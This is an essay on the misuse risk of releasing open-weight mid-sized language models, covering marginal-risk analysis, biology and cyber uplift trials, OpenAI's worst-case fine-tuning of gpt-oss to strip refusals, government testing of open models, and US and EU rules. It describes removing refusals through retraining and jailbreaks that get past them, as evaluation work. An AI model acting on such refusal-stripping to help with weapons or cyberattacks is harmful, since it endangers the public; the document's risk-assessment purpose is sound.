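Filtering is harder to reconcile with full openness. If a developer released both its training text and the larger pool it was selected from, as Ai2 did, anyone could compare them and find any dangerous material that had been removed. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed documents for this reason, though they published the filter's code. But secrecy also carries a risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress historical events or political views, and that filtering public datasets can affect other developers'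 models without their knowledge. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its filtering criteria and letting independent reviewers inspect the removed text.

Roland and colleagues propose a way to preserve research that would otherwise be lost. For each sensitive subject, they add a small module to every layer of the model. During training, text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, so most of the knowledge is stored in the module, which the developer can remove. In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, even after a limited attempt to restore the knowledge. From one training run, they could produce versions with any combination of four subjects.

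A developer could publish the model without its virology module and give the complete version to approved biosecurity researchers. Because the two versions would share all their other weights, many findings about the public version would probably hold for the complete one. The developer would have to guard the missing module as carefully as any closed model, because if it leaked, anyone could add it back to a public copy.

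## How much a release adds to misuse

Attackers can undo most safeguards in a published model, so its marginal risk, or how much it adds to existing dangers, matters a great deal. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for estimating this risk. They used it to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models made the danger worse.

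### A 32-billion-parameter model and cyberattacks

A developer about to publish a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that programs well may want to know how much it would add to cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues start by naming the threat precisely, because people who discuss cyber risk often lump different attacks together. The threat might be a small criminal gang that has one server, can program a little and wants to break into companies that are slow to install security updates. An intelligence service would need a separate analysis, since it has its own experts and far more money.

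The second and third steps cover the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Criminals have long had free tools that search software for flaws, and they often don't need new flaws. Sanabria (2026) suggests in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers can still exploit many flaws that have been known for years. Companies install updates, layer their defences so that one flaw isn't enough to break in, and pay outsiders who report flaws. These measures help whichever model the attacker used.

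The fourth step is the comparison itself, and the result depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the new model would add for the gang |
|---|---|
| No language models | Considerable help with writing and understanding code |
| Earlier 32-billion-parameter models | Only the improvement since the last release |
| The largest open models | Lower hardware needs, but less capability |
| A closed model through an API | No monitoring and no account to close, but less capability |

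The third row is the most realistic baseline for a gang that can rent computing power. Cost would hardly stop such a gang from using a larger model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. The 32-billion-parameter model would mainly add privacy, because the gang could run it on its own machine, without a hosting company that might notice the misuse.

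The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Companies could use the same model to look for flaws in their own software, and software makers could get fixes to users faster. The last step is to state the assumptions, which here are mainly that larger open models remain available and that the gang can use them without attracting attention. If both hold, the new model's marginal risk is probably small.

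Kapoor and colleagues also found a low marginal risk from using open models to search for software flaws automatically. They knew of no evidence that attackers had done this successfully, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But they were writing in early 2024, and models have since become far better at programming. Kapoor and colleagues found a high marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, the images had already harmed people, and defenders had few good options.

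The method covers only known kinds of misuse, and it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. A developer could find a small marginal risk and still have no reason to release the model, or find a larger risk that the research benefits outweigh.

### Small increments that add up

If developers compare each model only with the last, they can find every release acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Let *R*ᵢ be the expected yearly harm once *i* models are public. The marginal risks of *n* releases add up to

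$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - R_{i-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

Suppose each release raises the harm from misuse by 3% and developers accept any increase under 5%. They would approve every release, but after 24 of them the harm would have doubled.

Comparing a model with what others are about to publish can hide even more of the added misuse. If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing because the other's will be available anyway, even though the two together may add a great deal.

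This objection is stronger against a general policy than against a single release. A developer that holds back a 32-billion-parameter model can't withdraw the larger ones already released, so the marginal comparison correctly describes the effect of its decision. A government that sets rules for every developer can influence the whole series of releases, so it should measure risk from a fixed starting point, such as the models available on a given date. Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step allows other baselines like this, including hypothetical ones.

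Total misuse doesn't have to rise with every release, because defences improve and many new models only duplicate what others can do. The releases that most need scrutiny are the first to offer a dangerous ability. A mid-sized model is rarely the first open model with a given ability, but it may be the first with that ability to run on a single GPU.

### Biology

The best evidence on biology comes from trials that compare people who can use language models with people who have only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks of access to a laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of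 the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would succeed. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored. More of that group also succeeded at growing cells, 69% compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

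After the trial, the team pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone do the work probably matters a lot in a laboratory.

Models helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to answer questions and complete programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants and was only partly randomised. The team randomly assigned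 most participants, but the ten without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models.

The two results are compatible, because novices who get better answers may still fail at the lab work needed to make a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Neither trial measured how much models help trained biologists, who might benefit more because they could spot wrong answers.

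Hong and colleagues tested no open-weight models. Participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Zhang and colleagues also relied mainly on closed frontier models. Still, the results may be a rough guide to today's mid-sized models, which are a year or more behind the frontier. Claude Opus 4, which participants in both trials could use, scored 80% on the science test GPQA Diamond according to the research group Epoch AI, about the same as gpt-oss-120b. But a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well a model advises on laboratory work, and someone should repeat the trials with mid-sized models.

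According to Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models can produce laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. It treats the effect on real-world risk as very uncertain, because practical barriers to making a weapon remain. The report also covers specialised biological AI tools, which are separate from general reasoning models. Of the best-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Attackers can already get these tools, so the baseline for measuring the risk added by a new reasoning model should include them. A reasoning model could add to the danger if it helped people without specialist training use them.

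### Cyberattacks

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI had reached a similar estimate in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it tested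 only a few networks.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held. Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and it matched a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger security, though neither could complete the hardest one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but that it fell well short of the strongest closed American models.

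None of the leading open models in these comparisons was mid-sized. The estimates therefore measure how soon someone with a large server can get frontier capability, and the lag for a model that runs on one GPU must be at least as long. They are also a baseline for judging mid-sized releases, because a 32-billion-parameter model adds less to cyber risk when attackers can already download GLM-5.3.

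Large open models can already do some dangerous work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Even so, the result makes Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk look out of date for the largest open models, though it doesn't show that a model a small fraction of their size could do the same.

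### Recorded misuse

There is little public evidence of harm from open reasoning models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses OECD incident records up to August 2026, found that fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks were frequent but that misuse in biology was not. A count by type of harm can't show how many cases involved open weights, or whether the same people would have caused the same harm without them.

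Criminals use AI. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI attack tools. Sanabria reported in September that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks, but he had not seen an increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. Sellers of AI attack tools may exaggerate what the tools can do. Kapoor and colleagues found advertisements for tools said to find software flaws automatically, but couldn't tell whether the tools used open models.

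The best-documented harm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, sexual images made without consent, comes from image models. Researchers reportedly built a Chinese military model on Llama, which is a clearer case of someone using an open language model against its developer's wishes, but we can learn little from it about how much harm such models have done.

Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the worst predictions about cyberattacks were not coming true. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the capability that made Anthropic's Claude Mythos so alarming in April, yet little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights were released. His argument was followed by a surge in reports of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his argument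 but was nervous about it.

Neither event is good evidence about open models. A report of a flaw often means a defender found it first, and Lambert doesn't link the suspected theft to any particular model. But a month is also too short to show that a release was harmless, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and victims may take months to discover a break-in.

Counts of misuse are also too low because developers can't see much of it. The company behind a closed model can publish what it learns from suspicious conversations, but someone who runs an open model at home leaves no conversations for the developer to review, and the victim of a phishing message usually can't tell which model wrote it. According to IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.

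Differences in detection could greatly distort the recorded figures. In a hypothetical case, criminals misuse open and closed models 1,000 times each. If companies detect a fifth of the closed cases and investigators can identify the model in one open case in a hundred, the public record will contain 200 closed cases and 10 open ones. A short list of incidents therefore can't establish whether open models are safe, since nobody knows how many cases are missing.

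Closed models don't prevent all misuse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. An open model adds less to misuse when people can already get the same help from a closed one, although the closed model's developer can investigate misuse and improve the safeguards.

### How long mid-sized models stay behind

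Releasing a mid-sized model currently adds little to misuse, partly because larger open models are much better. Whether mid-sized models remain safe to release depends on how quickly frontier capability reaches smaller hardware. If mid-sized models are *L* months behind closed models, they will cross a danger threshold *L* months after a closed model does, and defenders have that long to prepare.

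In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one top gaming GPU could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, OpenAI's o1, a closed model from December 2024, scored 52 on an Artificial Analysis index, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later.

A newer forecast implies a longer wait. At a 2026 conference (AI Engineer, 2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory in about 18 months, which he called a conservative estimate. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models in AISI's cyber tests, so the total lag would be 22 to 25 months. The table applies both estimates to a threshold set at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model whose cyber skills were a large jump in April 2026.

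| Estimate | *L* | When a one-GPU model would cross |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general tests | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Osman's forecast plus AISI's cyber lag | 22 to 25 months | February to May 2028 |

For cyberattacks, the early end of Epoch AI's range is too early, because mid-sized models can't be closer to the frontier than the best open model of any size, which was six to seven months behind in October. The gap between the best one-GPU models and the top models was equal to about fifteen months of progress at the recent pace, which suggests a date in mid-2027.

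*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a more general rule, that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every few months. If the halving time is *h* months, the time needed to get the performance of an *N*-parameter model from one with *M* parameters is

$$h \times \log_2\frac{N}{M}$$

Going from DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters to 32 billion takes about 4.4 halvings. That would take 13 months if each halving took three months, and 26 months if each took six.

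Falling prices also suggest rapid progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. However, price is a poor guide to the hardware a model needs, because mixture-of-experts designs cut running costs but not memory requirements.

These extrapolations could be wrong in either direction. Small models may match a large one's average score but know fewer obscure facts. The Qwen3 model that matched o1 on the index scored four points lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond (71% against 75%) and three points lower on MMLU-Pro, which also requires broad knowledge. Small models could therefore take longer to reach a threshold that depends on specialised virology than one that depends on programming. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so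 the real lag may be longer than the lag in benchmark scores.

Poor memory may not be the main obstacle, though. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested models on 25 tasks based on biomedical studies that came out after their training data ended. Without the studies' data, the mid-sized Qwen3.8 27B passed 24% of the tasks, almost the same as the 27% for GLM-5.3, a larger open model, while the closed GPT-6 Astra passed 51%. When the models could analyse the data with tools, Qwen passed 56%, GLM 81% and Astra 95%. Qwen fell far behind GLM only when it had to do the analysis. If this also holds for cyberattacks, small models will become able to carry out long attacks with many steps later than they master short tasks, but one test with 25 tasks is weak evidence for that prediction.

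Other changes could shorten the lag. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 entirely through post-training, using the same base model. Better methods could similarly make a mid-sized model more dangerous after its release, when other people retrain it. A developer that considers only the model as published may therefore underestimate the marginal risk. Conversely, a crackdown on distillation or a decision by Alibaba to stop publishing good models could slow progress. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made.

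A rule that exempts every model below a certain size would become less safe each year as small models improve. Regulators could still use size to decide which models to examine first, since mid-sized models are usually weaker, but they would need to keep revising the limit. Defences may also improve during the lag. A model that could break into many companies in 2026 may be much less dangerous in 2028 if those companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

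### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. Defenders later relied on it after the breach at Hugging Face.

Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to expect that AI will sometimes help defenders more than attackers. A company can examine its own source code and monitor its own network, while an attacker usually sees much less of both. But defenders must fix every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. The Firefox experiment also shows that publishing a fix can help attackers by revealing the flaw before users have installed the update. Software makers could reduce that danger by distributing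 fixes sooner, whatever happens to open models.

Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot, because attackers would soon have similar tools anyway. This is a good argument for urgent defensive work, which cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for that same week. It is a weaker argument for publishing the next dangerous model immediately, because even a six-month delay gives defenders with early access to closed models time to find and fix flaws before the same capability becomes freely available.

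Large software companies can use the best closed models, so a mid-sized open model adds little to their defences. It is more useful to a hospital or a small company that can't send its code and network records to an outside service. Even a model that finds only the more obvious flaws is valuable to them, because ordinary criminals tend to exploit those flaws.

The balance is less favourable in biology, where defences can take years to build, as Anthropic's Amodei warned. Wide access to dangerous biological knowledge also helps defence less, because fewer people develop vaccines or monitor outbreaks, and controlled access could serve many of them. A mid-sized model that is good at programming but knows little specialised virology would keep most of the defensive benefits while adding less to the biological risk, which is more serious.

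## What testing before release can show

The simplest safety test is to send a model dangerous requests and count how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this covers only the version the developer releases, which an attacker can retrain. The team, all from OpenAI, therefore made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could, tested it and kept it private.

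OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and a retrained version on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20% on these questions. The ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would have recorded a perfect safety result and missed that the model contained a good deal of knowledge about the subject.

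### A deliberately worsened copy

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. This is a demanding standard, since the original training run cost only about $4.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

OpenAI made one copy of gpt-oss for biology and one for cybersecurity, the two areas in which it thought retraining might plausibly make the model dangerous. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but it judged that gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level in that area for retraining to get it there. Retraining removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests and left its general abilities intact. The team then trained it further in each area with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning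 system, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI compared its model's scores on related tasks with those of scientists. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then made the overall judgement.

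The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model the company had already judged to be below High. The open models were DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Comparison score | Worst-case copy |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus of experts) | Below |
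| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% (experts) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |
| Professional hacking challenges | o3's score | 3 points below |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | 0% (o3) | 0% without hints |

OpenAI's model card describes the 54% figure as the consensus score of 19 scientists, but its paper describes it as the 80th percentile of individual scores. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because every model also scored below the scientists' median of 42%. The multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because every model beat the 63% threshold for a strong individual expert.

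According to the paper, the worst-case copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the copy averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web browsing. According to the model card, SecureBio's broader assessment, which included design tasks and manual probing, found that the copy was less reliable than o3 and that its answers had less depth.

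Retraining did little for cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking: it misjudged time limits, fumbled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far sheer persistence could take it, by adding an exponent, *α*, to the earlier formula for pass@*k*:

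$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If *α* is below 1, attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each extra one adds less. The fit implied that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Attackers could make that many attempts against their own copy of a program, but on a live network somebody would probably notice.

The tests also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result is only weak evidence about stricter filters.

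### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess its method: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the data and training, and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

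One of these changes considerably improved the biology tests. To keep training data out of them, OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, with three questions on each.

OpenAI declined to rerun every test with stronger agent software that picks the best of several attempts, because it had partly tried this and expected little further gain. Reviewers considered one protocol test unrealistic and wanted to drop it from the danger criteria. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap.

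The reviewers could improve the method but had no power to stop the release. SecureBio's own tests provided some independent evidence on biology, but OpenAI reported no equivalent outside test in cybersecurity.

### The danger level and the comparison

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It answered no to both. A developer can get a reassuring answer to one of these questions and still get an alarming answer to the other.

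Suppose a model is dangerous if it scores 60 or more on some test. The best existing open model scores 63 after retraining, and a new model scores 62. The new model doesn't advance what attackers can do, so a developer that only compared the two would publish it, even though it is above the danger level. If the existing model scored 40 and the new one 55, the new model would be a large advance but still below the danger level.

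The comparison also depends on the date. OpenAI began with R1 as its main open baseline. Partway through the testing, Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the worst-case copy in biology. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models. If it had released the same weights a few weeks earlier, it might have reached a different conclusion. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases in risk add up.

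OpenAI's comparison erred on the side of caution in one respect. Because the team did not retrain the rival models, it underestimated what attackers could already get from them and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

### How much a pass proves

If a model is dangerous with probability *p*, and the tests catch a dangerous model with probability *d* and never fail a safe one, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

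$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before testing (*p*), and the tests catch half of dangerous models (*d*), a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch nine in ten, that chance falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured *d* for any real set of tests.

Tests probably miss things, partly because the testers may not get the most out of a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't try giving the model back the text OpenAI had filtered out. After a release, thousands of people can spend months trying approaches one team never thought of.

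The tools used with a model also improve, even though its weights stay the same. gpt-oss did badly at cyberattacks mostly because it managed long tasks poorly, and developers have worked hard on that problem since 2025. Better software can keep an agent on schedule, divide up its work or make it try again. OpenAI's cybersecurity result was therefore good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025 but is weaker now. OpenAI could repeat the tests today, but if they showed that the model had become dangerous, it couldn't take the weights back.

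The tests measure real harm only indirectly, and their scores can overstate or understate the danger. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with frontier models did no better on the core tasks than novices with the internet, so a high score on written questions may overstate the danger. A low score may reflect a badly written test. Scores are also imprecise. OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 questions from the unpublished protocols, and a score near the 36.4% threshold has a standard error of almost 7 points. The threshold is roughly the third-best score among only 12 scientists.

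Finally, OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and it also defined the High level and chose the tests. It judged the model largely by comparison with o3, which it had earlier judged to be below High. The margin in biology may have been thin, because OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High. But outsiders have the weights and a general description of the method, so they can check much of this assessment, which they can't do for OpenAI's closed models.

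### What other developers published

OpenAI disclosed far more about worst-case danger than the other developers in Casper and colleagues' survey. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 as releases whose developers used the models' refusals to estimate possible harm. That is a little unfair to Meta, which also tested whether Llama 3 helped volunteers plan attacks, though it didn't use a copy that had been made more dangerous.

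| Release | What the developer published about danger |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Refusals, danger-level tests and tests of worsened copies |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Refusals and trials with volunteers |
| Gemma, first generation (Google) | Mainly refusals |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | A few sentences on choosing training data for safety |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for |
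| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | No results on cyberattacks, agent security or safeguards |

The last row comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and GLM-5.2 is much larger than a mid-sized model. A developer that publishes nothing may still have run tests, but outsiders can't tell. At present, such a developer also avoids the kind of criticism that OpenAI invited by publishing its limitations.

### What government testers found

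CAISI mostly tests open models after their release. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

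CAISI left GLM-5.2's own refusals in place in all its tests. Anyone who hosts the model can remove those refusals, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were stricter in this respect, although CAISI had the advantage of being independent of the model's developer.

That independence was useful in checking Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.8 at 87%. On a private, uncontaminated test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

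Testers reported on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. In 41 tasks, it never developed an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

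UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the model's refusals did nothing to stop the attacks. Still, the episode shows that a gap of a week or two between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights is enough for outsiders to learn something useful. The gap would do more good if the developer agreed beforehand what result would delay the release.

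Government testers have concentrated on the largest open models. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its cyber tests because they were candidates for the strongest open model in that field. In April 2026, CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. It had earlier found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Concentrating on the largest models is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves developers to test most mid-sized models themselves.

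### American rules

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials described that framework to AI companies. It exempts open-weight models, according to *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

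Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, which covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model, and the framework does not restrict open models after their release. Fortune (2026) noted a suggestion that exempting open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

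The exemption was in doubt almost immediately. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials said at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

Outsiders can't check whether this happened. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not establish which models it covers. The position in December is no clearer. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*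 on lobbying by the Business Software Alliance, so at least some software companies still think lawmakers might restrict open models.

Most mid-sized models would fall outside the framework in either version, because they are open and well behind the frontier. Chinese developers are a separate problem, since the framework relies on voluntary cooperation. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

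### European rules and the compute threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Most providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. None of the four duties involves testing for dangerous capabilities.

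The Act requires testing for models with "systemic risk", and open models are not exempt. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

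The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, two for predicting the next token and four for working out how to adjust the weights. For a dense model with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of text, about as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3, this gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about 70% of the threshold. The developer could train on up to 52 trillion tokens before crossing it, though reinforcement learning also counts towards the total. Olmo 3 32B, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, reaches only about a tenth of the threshold. For mixture-of-experts models, only the active parameters count in this calculation, so even those at the top of the mid-sized range usually fall well below the threshold. OpenAI didn't publish the number of training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, but 2.1 million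 H100-hours at a typical 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 120 billion parameters, however, would cross the threshold after about 14 trillion tokens.

Regulators like to use training computation as a measure because it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. But it is a poor measure of what a distilled model can do, because the estimate leaves out the computation used to train the teacher model. A fixed computation threshold, like a size limit, also becomes less safe as small models improve. The Commission could address this by using its power to designate models individually, but it would need evidence about their capabilities, and hardly anyone is collecting that evidence for mid-sized models.

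The Act places little burden on research groups that retrain someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original's training computation. For the 32-billion-parameter example, that would take about 1.6 million H100-hours, while ServiceNow used about 2,300 to train Apriel-Reasoner. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, though a model published for anyone to use might not qualify.

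### A test that a small laboratory could run

OpenAI's method is far too expensive for a university. It needed a frontier company's training system, specialist data and several panels of scientists with doctorates. If every laboratory had to use this method, most would stop publishing models. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government standardise testing but accepted that methods might vary with a model's capabilities, limitations and uses. A sensible rule would first consider what the laboratory has changed.

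A group that fine-tunes Qwen on mathematics has probably added very little danger. It can reasonably run the same safety and capability tests before and after training and publish both sets of results. The main concern is an accidental loss of refusals, which Hossain and colleagues found even after training on harmless data. The test needs enough questions to be informative. If two models get different results on 15% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points with 50 questions and 1.7 points with 500.

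A group that trains a model of any size on virology or on breaking into software should have an outside specialist test the model with its refusals disabled before publishing anything. The training may have increased the model's dangerous capabilities. If no suitable specialist is available, the group can publish its results and hold back the weights.

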